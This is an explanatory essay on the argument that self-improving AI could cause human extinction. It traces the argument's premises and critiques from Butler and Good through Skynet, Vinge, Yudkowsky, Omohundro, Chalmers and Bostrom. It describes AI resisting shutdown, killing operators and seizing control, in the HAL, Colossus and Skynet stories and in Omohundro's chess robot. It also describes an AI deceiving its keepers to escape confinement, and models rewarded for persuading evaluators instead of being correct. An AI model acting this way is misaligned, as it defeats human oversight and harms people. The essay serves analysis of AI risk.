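# Self-improving AI and human extinction: the argument, its science-fiction image and the evidence

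## What the extinction argument claims

The extinction argument holds that AI systems that can improve AI may become far more capable than people, pursue goals that nobody intended, take control and end the human species. The statistician I. J. Good described the self-improvement part in 1965, and later writers added the rest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, is a prominent defender of the argument today. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Many specialists disagree, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a field that remains split over the risks and timing of self-improving AI and over whether explosive self-improvement is possible at all.

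### Five linked claims

The argument breaks down into five claims, each of which takes the earlier ones for granted:

1. AI systems come to do the work of AI research.
2. The gains compound, each generation of AI building a better one, until there is superintelligence.
3. The superintelligent system is misaligned: it pursues something other than what its developers or users want.
4. It can take control from people, and does.
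5. The loss of control ends in human extinction.

Each claim in the argument needs its own support, as a hypothetical example shows. A company's AI cuts the time needed to build its next model from twelve months to six. If the next model saves no further time because the easy discoveries are gone, research is faster but there is no intelligence explosion. If the savings keep growing and produce a superintelligence, it may still do what its developers want. If it doesn't, the developers may notice and switch it off. If it copies itself to computers that nobody can reach, people have lost control of it but are still alive. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply the same standard to every account of AI catastrophe, arguing that evidence for one step does not establish the whole path.

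The argument also needs all five claims to be true, which makes a confident conclusion harder to justify. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones true, should give all five together about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). This figure isn't the total risk from AI, because it leaves out routes to disaster that don't require all five claims. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes one such route without superintelligence. Companies and governments put millions of AIs of roughly human ability in charge of much of the economy and of weapons systems, and a conflict between people and these AIs ends in destruction.

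The three philosophers also shift the burden of proof to optimists. Their own version of the argument has only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They ask what would have to happen for people to survive, and find four main possibilities: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough, humanity bans the research, the goals of powerful AIs keep them from destroying people, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. On this view, an optimist must explain which of these will work and why. The shift does not change the calculated probability of disaster, since disaster requires every safeguard to fail just as it requires every premise to hold.

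### Self-improvement, explosion and superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which in turn build still better ones. Writers differ widely on how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the whole range from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains merely speed up progress by some multiple or quickly fizzle out. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. People who agree on every fact about current AI can therefore disagree about whether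 recursive self-improvement has begun. For example, AI has already found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in AI software, and it helps to write the code of new AI systems. Such work can count as an early stage of the process under Ord's definition, but not under Anthropic's. The wider definition is more useful for testing the argument because it does not settle in advance where the process leads.

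Recursive self-improvement might lead to an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats self-improvement as the mechanism, the explosion as the process and the "singularity", a popular word for the supposed turning point, as the end state. It also reports a stricter test from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who requires that the improvement increase the system's ability to improve, not just its performance at some task. For example, getting better at designing experiments would help an AI build its successor, but getting better at chess would not.

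Even then the gains may not compound. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states that an explosion requires AI to improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to find. Sceptics add that testing each idea requires scarce and expensive computer chips, so a vast number of artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. AlphaGo Zero was not one, because it could only play the board game Go. But in three days it went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human, which MIRI takes as a sign that AI need not stay at the human level for long once it gets there. MIRI's case relies on hardware as well as self-improvement. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and an AI can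 often gain computing power simply by running on more chips.

### How developers train a language model

Most of the current evidence about these claims comes from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. A large model has many billions of weights, which are set through training rather than by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the two main stages of training.

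In pre-training, developers feed the model a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with what actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make the same mistake less likely. This continues for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" can continue almost any text, but it doesn't consistently answer questions or finish tasks.

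Post-training shapes how the model behaves. Developers first have the model imitate examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and an algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. The scores may come from people who say which of several answers they prefer or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This "chain of thought" helps with hard problems and gives researchers something to read when they want to know how a model reached its answer.

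On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers surround it with software that acts on what it writes. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a faulty program. The model writes a command to open the file. The surrounding software, or "scaffolding", runs the command and returns the file's contents to the model as text. The model then writes another command, perhaps to change a line and run a test, and the loop continues until the test succeeds or the model stops. With a web browser, a memory and access to a company's servers, the same loop can carry out long projects with little human oversight. Much of AI research is work of this kind, such as writing code, running experiments and reading the results. If the first claim in the chain comes true, it will therefore be through agents.

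### Misalignment and loss of control

During this training, developers reward behaviour rather than writing a goal into the model, and they hope that the model will behave similarly in situations they did not foresee. Misalignment is the difference between what the system ends up pursuing and what its developers or users want it to pursue. Having a "goal" here can simply mean that the system keeps steering towards some result as circumstances change. It need not involve feelings or consciousness.

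Bengio and colleagues describe two ways the difference can arise. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. Second, the reward may be right but the model learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. Both experiments show that misalignment happens in small systems with little at stake, but not whether it would persist in a far more capable system whose developers were looking for it.

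Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems. Bengio and colleagues say it requires an AI that has the abilities to undermine control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A misaligned chatbot with no access to anything important would lack the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues also recognise a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any struggle. The five-step argument is about the active form.

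Defenders of the argument link a wrong goal to a struggle for control through instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. This is one of the most disputed steps in the argument. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) takes it seriously but explains how a critic can resist it, by arguing that a misaligned AI may find more direct ways to its goal than pursuing extreme power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes further and argues that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in a form strong enough for the extinction argument.

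### What counts as extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. Existential risk is a wider term that also covers any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation can never recover. It can include a future in which people live on, even in comfort, but have permanently lost any real say over where civilisation goes.

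Writers often fail to distinguish these outcomes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI commentator Holden Karnofsky, who argues that AI could "defeat" all of humanity, by which he means that it could kill, enslave or forcibly contain people. Of these, only killing could amount to extinction. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, but not a world in which AI systems hold political power while people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

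Anyone who argues that AI would cause literal extinction has to explain why nobody would survive anywhere, given that people live all over the world in very different conditions and some could adapt to severe disruption. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which comes from a group that takes the danger of AI takeover seriously, puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25 per cent if misaligned AIs seize power. The author admits that this is a guess, but it shows that a person can accept the first four claims and doubt the fifth.

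### Misuse and present harms

Public discussion often confuses the extinction argument with two other worries. One is misuse, in which people turn AI into a weapon. A September 2026 Axios explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, sorts expert fears into two broad paths, humans weaponising very powerful AI and humans losing control of it. If a terrorist group uses an AI to help design a biological weapon, the AI is doing exactly what its user wants. Better alignment with the user's wishes would not prevent that, and could make the AI more useful to the group. The remedies are refusals that users cannot talk a model out of and controls on access to dangerous materials. Misuse could kill huge numbers of people, but it requires neither recursive self-improvement nor an AI with goals of its own.

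The other worry is about harm that AI does already or may do soon, such as biased decisions, breaches of privacy and lost jobs. Researchers can count cases of these harms, which nobody can do for extinction. The two subjects also compete for attention, and official bodies divide them up differently. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability, though it kept a chapter on the labour market. A biased hiring program is evidence that developers do not fully control what their systems learn, so it has some bearing on misalignment, but it provides very little evidence about whether an AI could take over.

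Atoosa Kasirzadeh tries to connect the two subjects in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Alongside the sudden takeover, Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" path, on which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economic and political structures until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. If that is right, present harms may be part of an existential risk, but they would still not support the five-step argument, which depends on superintelligence and a loss of control.

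### The version from the films

The films gave the public a picture of the argument's conclusion without its reasoning. In the *Terminator* series, a military computer network turns on people and tries to wipe them out. Sienicki and Sienicki object that popular stories of this type add a conscious, hostile machine, which the mechanisms of harm do not require. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology complains that people in AI policy, too, often regard loss of control as close to science fiction.

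## From machine-uprising stories to Skynet, 1863 to 1993

Writers began imagining machines that replace their makers in the 1860s, long before the idea appeared in films. Some of the people who turned it into a serious argument had read such stories, advised on them or written their own.

### Butler and Čapek

On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter headed "Darwin Among the Machines" by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in his twenties who later became a well-known novelist. In the text collected in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that had developed from the lever much faster than animals or plants had. In his account, usefulness to people took the place of natural selection. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to do for machines what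 intellect had done for humans, who would then be the inferior race.

Butler expected people to survive under the machines as horses and dogs do under people, probably in more comfort than before, because the machines would still need someone to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Machines already helped to make other machines, and he saw that they would no longer depend on people if they could ever reproduce without help, though he thought that day very remote. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, adding that if this was already impossible, then human servitude had begun. The letter is half joking, but it describes what researchers now call passive loss of control and gives a reason why this might not lead to extinction. Butler reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines out of fear.

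The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour, in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play that opened in Prague in January 1921. His robots are artificial workers of flesh and blood. A factory sells them in huge numbers, governments arm them, and people stop working and having children. After one of the factory's scientists alters some robots to make them more human, the robots revolt and kill everyone except a builder named Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. The robots then discover that they cannot make more of themselves, because the only copy of the formula has burned. In the epilogue, two robots who have fallen in love seem likely to found a new race.

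Čapek's play has a robot takeover and the near-extinction of humans, but no recursive self-improvement. The robots cannot copy themselves, let alone design better robots.

### Turing on the radio

Thirty years later the mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave two talks on BBC radio about thinking machines. The first was part of a series by five British computing pioneers on the Third Programme, a highbrow station whose broadcasts typically drew around 90,000 listeners. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) found that the speakers repeatedly reassured the public that they were not building the "electronic brains" described in newspapers. Douglas Hartree, who opened the series, said a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly".

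*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes from the broadcast of 15 May, in which Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He said that people ought to feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep such machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

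Turing's second talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), went further. It proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and letting a schoolmaster educate it. The schoolmaster would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and the machine would learn to repeat choices that had turned out well. The scheme resembles the reinforcement learning that developers use on language models today. Once the method had started, Turing said, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people would have to expect the machines to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's Erewhon".

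Scholars still disagree about how far Turing was joking. The machines in his talk improve through education and conversation, and he did not explain why cleverer machines would want control or how they would get it.

### Good's argument of 1965

I. J. Good supplied a mechanism for the rapid improvement. He had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War and joined him at Manchester University afterwards (The Guardian, *Irving John "Jack" Good*). *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) dates Good's first description of an intelligence explosion to 1959. The famous version began as talks in 1962 and 1963, according to a note by Good reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

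Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with a hope: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Most of the paper is about how to build one, and Good guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The argument for an explosion takes up a single paragraph, which Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reprints. It has five steps:

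1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

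The first three steps work well for one round of improvement. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, its design is within human ability, and a machine that designs better than any human should be able to improve on it. The same reasoning does not cover the second round, because the new machine is beyond anything people could have designed, and being better than people at design doesn't guarantee the ability to improve on it.

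Good needed premises he did not state to get from one improvement to an intelligence explosion. He said that designing machines is one intellectual skill among others, but he also had to assume that skill alone is enough to build better ones. A better machine may need new materials, a new factory and years of tests, and even a brilliant designer has to wait for these.

He also had to assume that the gains from successive redesigns do not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. The total gain would never reach 20 points, even if the redesigns continued forever.

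An intelligence explosion also depends on speed. If each machine is a tenth better than the last but takes five years to design and build, fifty years of steady self-improvement produce a machine about 2.6 times as good as the first. That would be valuable, but too slow to be called an explosion. Ray Solomonoff, another pioneer of AI, developed a growth model to address the question of speed in 1985. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis still rests on growth assumptions without enough support.

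The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

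The danger in Good's argument comes from its condition about docility. He said that people would depend on the machine itself to tell them how to control it, but they could trust its advice only if it were already docile enough to give it honestly. They would therefore need some control before they asked, and Good did not explain how to get it. He did not claim that the machine would be hostile, or even that it would probably disobey. Barrat complains that writers who quote Good's paragraph nearly always drop the docility condition, along with the opening sentence about survival, and so turn a conditional hope into a plain prediction.

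Good later changed his mind about the hope. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, he said he had written the opening sentence "during the Cold War" and now suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction". He believed international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Competition explains why people might build a dangerous machine despite the risk, but it doesn't show that the machine would be dangerous.

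### HAL and Colossus

Journalists were already connecting computers with monsters when Good's paper appeared. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in the business magazine *Fortune*, Burck (1964) compared the new anxiety about computers with older fears of Frankenstein's creature and the androids of science-fiction magazines. Burck thought the computer made these fears more real and immediate than any earlier invention had.

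Stanley Kubrick consulted Good while making *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Accounts differ on when: Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says Good went to Hollywood in 1967 to advise on scientific matters, while an archive blog from the same university places the work before his move to the United States that year. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* notes that Arthur C. Clarke, the film's co-writer, also used the names of Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky to explain how the computer HAL 9000 can think. In Clarke's novel, the two men have discovered how to make neural networks generate themselves.

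HAL runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter and knows the mission's purpose, which mission control has hidden from the two astronauts who are awake. When HAL reports a fault that they cannot find, they shut themselves in a small craft where it cannot hear them and agree to disconnect it if it proves unreliable. HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let the other astronaut, Dave Bowman, back into the ship. It tells him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL's higher functions one by one.

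HAL is one of the machines in these stories closest to the modern idea of misalignment. When the astronauts threaten to switch it off, killing them protects both its assignment and itself. Clarke's novel traces the breakdown to a conflict between HAL's orders to keep a secret and its built-in requirement to report accurately. But HAL never builds a more capable version of itself, and one man with a simple tool can defeat it.

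*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, gives the machine far more power. The American government hands control of its nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link. They start by exchanging simple arithmetic and soon reach mathematics that no human knows. When the governments cut the link, each machine launches a missile, and the governments give in too late to save a Soviet town. Scientists then try to disarm the warheads in secret. Colossus catches them, detonates missiles in their silos and announces that it will rule the world, promising to end war, famine and disease.

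Colossus's makers built it to prevent war, and they deliberately made it impossible to switch off because they feared a Soviet attack more than their own computer. Colossus does not want to kill humanity, and it could claim to be doing what they asked. The film ends with humans having permanently lost control and most of them still alive, which would count as an existential catastrophe but not as extinction.

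### Skynet

Nuclear missiles left leaders only minutes to decide whether an attack was real, so automation was attractive even though computer errors were frightening. In November 1979 a training program run by mistake on the live computers of NORAD, the North American air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield that would depend heavily on computers. James Cameron's *The Terminator* followed in 1984.

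The main story of The Terminator is a chase. A machine with human skin arrives from 2029 to kill Sarah Connor, whose unborn son John will lead the human resistance, and a soldier named Kyle Reese arrives to protect her. Reese explains the future war in a few lines. The military built a network of defence computers, connected it to everything and trusted it to run it all. The network, Skynet, became intelligent, decided that all people were a threat, not just those on the other side, and started a nuclear war. Its machines rounded up the survivors and brought humanity close to extinction before John Connor taught people to fight back. By 2029 the humans have won, and Skynet sends its assassin into the past as a last resort.

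*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) adds dates and a cause. The company Cyberdyne builds a revolutionary processor from the remains of the first Terminator. After bombers with Cyberdyne computers fly perfectly without crews, the government puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence on 4 August 1997. Skynet learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fires American missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian reply will destroy its enemies at home, and three billion people die. The film came out as the Cold War was ending, and the young John Connor asks why Skynet would attack Russia when the Russians are now friends. The heroes destroy Cyberdyne's research to try to prevent the war.

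### Vinge turns the story into a forecast

Two years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge presented the end of the human era as something to plan for. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, but 2030 is still four years away.

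Vinge called this event "the Singularity" because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He noted that John von Neumann, another pioneer of computing, had used the same word in a conversation later paraphrased by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Von Neumann had apparently meant the ordinary acceleration of technology, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Once such intelligence drives progress, he reasoned, progress speeds up, including the creation of still more intelligent beings in still less time. He compared the change to the rise of humans. People can test designs in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can by letting animals live or die, and a superhuman mind would be faster still.

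Vinge thought that science fiction writers like himself had noticed the problem first. Those who tried to extrapolate technology honestly had run into "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not describe a world run by minds better than theirs. The same limit applies to his forecast, since someone who cannot describe such a world has little basis for saying that people will die in it. Vinge called physical extinction only one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening.

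Vinge thought Good had caught the essence of the runaway but ignored its most disturbing consequences. A machine of the kind Good described, he argued, would be no more a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He argued that locking it up would fail, and asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely invent "helpful advice" that also happened to set them free. He also objected to built-in rules like Isaac Asimov's laws for fictional robots. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. He thought a legal ban would fail for the same reason, since whoever ignored it would gain an advantage.

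The argument depends on incentives as well as machines, so it could fail if governments manage to cooperate. Vinge acknowledged that the forecast also had a technical weak point. If single neurons do much more computing than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. In that case, progress in chips would level off before any machine matched human intelligence, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing them.

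### Skynet compared with the argument

Skynet resembles this argument more than its reputation suggests. In both, people hand real power to a system because it works well and because a rival might get there first. The system's abilities then grow faster than its operators can follow, and it resists an attempt to switch it off. The motive in the first film is also fairly close. Reese describes a system that classes people as a threat and removes them, which is what instrumental convergence would predict of almost any agent that people were about to shut down. The two differ mostly in what triggers the attack and in what kind of opponent the system turns out to be.

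| Feature | Skynet in the first two films | The extinction argument |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in ability | Skynet learns at great speed, using a processor built from a future machine | Each generation of AI designs a better one |
| Trigger | Skynet becomes self-aware | The system is capable enough and has a goal that conflicts with human control; it need not be conscious |
| Attitude to people | It sees all of them as enemies | Hatred is unnecessary; people may simply be in the way |
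| Response to shutdown | It starts a nuclear war within moments | It resists, perhaps by deceit and before anyone reaches for the switch |
| Access to weapons | The government gives it the nuclear arsenal | People may grant the access, or the system may obtain it |
| Physical form | Armed machines, including robots that pass for human | Any means that works, including computers and human helpers |
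| Outcome | Survivors fight for decades and win | People cannot win against a superintelligence, and all of them die |

The films add consciousness to the argument, as some of its early defenders did. Vinge's first route to the singularity was a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Later versions of the argument dropped consciousness because the reasoning doesn't depend on it.

Skynet's rapid learning also differs from Good's mechanism, because *Terminator 2* never shows Skynet designing its successor during those 25 days in August. Its technology comes from a time loop, in which a machine from the future provides the parts for its own ancestor. In an extended cut of the film, Skynet has its own control problem and disables learning in the Terminators it sends out alone, so that they won't think too much for themselves.

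The war is the hardest part of Skynet's story to reconcile with the argument, because a superintelligence would be far better at strategy than any human general. Skynet fights human guerrillas for about three decades and loses. It is a formidable military computer but not a superintelligence. If it were one, John Connor could not plausibly lead the humans to victory.

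## The argument is worked out, 2000 to 2014

Good and Vinge had argued that machines could become far more intelligent than people, but neither had explained in detail how a machine would improve itself or why its goals would clash with human ones. Between 2000 and 2014, four people supplied most of the missing steps: the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. They turned the forecast into an argument whose premises critics could reject one at a time.

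### Seed AI

Yudkowsky was about twenty, with no formal training in AI, when he set out to build the kind of machine Good had described. In an early mailing-list post, he defined a "seed AI" as a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The program would make itself more intelligent, use the extra intelligence to redesign itself again, and repeat this until it reached the limits of its hardware or could invent nanotechnology, by which he meant a way to build new machinery very fast. In May 2000 he posted a guide to making one, declaring in his announcement that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived."

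A year later, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, considered what such a machine would do to people. He expected a single seed AI to become superintelligent very quickly and gain almost unlimited physical power, so that everything would depend on whether it was "Friendly". He argued that a safety designer should plan for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours, even if a cautious forecaster would say months or years. His analogy was a toll bridge, where someone forecasting income should cautiously assume half the expected traffic, but the bridge's engineer should assume ten times as much. This is a good reason to prepare for a sudden rise, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

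MIRI, which published the work under its earlier name, is much less hopeful today than Yudkowsky was then. In a mailing-list reply of February 2002, he guessed that 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into self-improvement and 10 per cent into Friendliness.

Language models do not closely fit the original idea of a seed AI, which improves by reading and rewriting its own program. A language model's abilities lie in billions of weights that nobody can read in that way. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) trace recursive self-improvement back to seed AI and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached its strong form, in which a system improves its own capacity to improve.

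### The 2008 chapter on global risk

Yudkowsky (2008) brought these ideas to academic readers in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. The chapter compares self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, in which each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 others to split. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to an average of 0.9994 more, one improvement starts a chain of about 1,700 (1 ÷ 0.0006) before the chain dies out. At 1.0006, the expected chain has no end. A tiny difference in ability could therefore separate ordinary progress from an intelligence explosion, and there might be little warning. However, the comparison assumes that the average stays the same, and it will fall if AIs find the easy improvements first.

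The chapter also contains an early account of misalignment. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed that developers train AIs to value human happiness by rewarding them for signs of it, such as smiling faces. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI trained in this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. Hibbard read a draft and replied in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, with one algorithm. He also thought that a superintelligence would be far too good at recognising people to be fooled by tiny pictures. But the AI in Yudkowsky's example could know that the pictures are not people and still prefer them, if its training had taught it to value the pictures.

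### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that even an AI with a harmless goal can be dangerous, because nearly any goal gives an AI reasons to do certain other things. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom later criticised the word for wrongly suggesting psychological urges. He noted that filing a tax return keeps people out of trouble whatever else they want, but nobody would normally say that they have a "drive" to do it.

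In the *AGI-08 Talk* that presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro asked the audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will resist being switched off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also seek more computing power, look for ways to improve itself and protect its goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that the robot would resist being made to value checkers too, since it would then play less chess. If an engineer keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to kill the engineer, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

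Omohundro's reasoning relies on a theorem from economics. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, paying for petrol without ending up better off. Omohundro thought that a self-improving AI would find and remove such flaws until it behaved as if it were maximising "expected utility", which means scoring each possible outcome, weighting the score by the outcome's probability and picking the action with the highest total. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort.

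The drives also depend on the goal. Omohundro pointed out that if the robot's goal is to raise the number on its internal win counter, it can change the number and never play again. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and so would have no reason to acquire more. A real chess program doesn't resist shutdown, because it considers only moves on the board. The argument applies to systems that also represent the world around the board, including the off switch, and can act in it.

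### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers, an Australian philosopher known for his work on consciousness, examined the other half of the argument, the intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

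1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only if no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle gets in the way. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

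For the first premise, he argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan ahead should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on whether the method used to build the AI can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. With machine learning, developers can nearly always improve the algorithm or train for longer.

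The third premise is Good's argument, which assumes without saying so that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations (1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107). The thesis fails if returns diminish, which Chalmers considered perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. To support the thesis, he mentioned that Turing's design abilities were only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, since Turing also had an education, colleagues and the work of earlier mathematicians.

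Chalmers recognised that "intelligence" might not be a single measurable thing, and showed that the argument does not need it to be. The argument needs some ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. But an AI that becomes superhuman at programming may not become equally good at politics or war, so anyone who expects it to take control from people has to show that those abilities rise too.

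He thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People may decide not to build the next machine, and an AI+ may be clever enough to see that creating a successor is not in its interests. Omohundro's chess robot would have the same reason not to build one, because a more capable successor that cared slightly less about chess would threaten the robot's goal.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. This was his answer to the common objection that a truly intelligent machine would be too wise to do anything so stupid. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and goals were the two axes of a graph, an AI could in principle sit at almost any point on it. Bostrom's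 examples include machines that want only to calculate the digits of pi, to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay or to make as many paperclips as possible.

These goals sound absurd because people judge other minds by their own. Bostrom illustrated this with an example from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. Covers of old science-fiction magazines showed insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if the aliens would be attracted to the same women as the magazines' readers.

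Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which is useful for any goal. Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. Bostrom argued that even if moral truths exist, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty makes people care about them. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some deep sense, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

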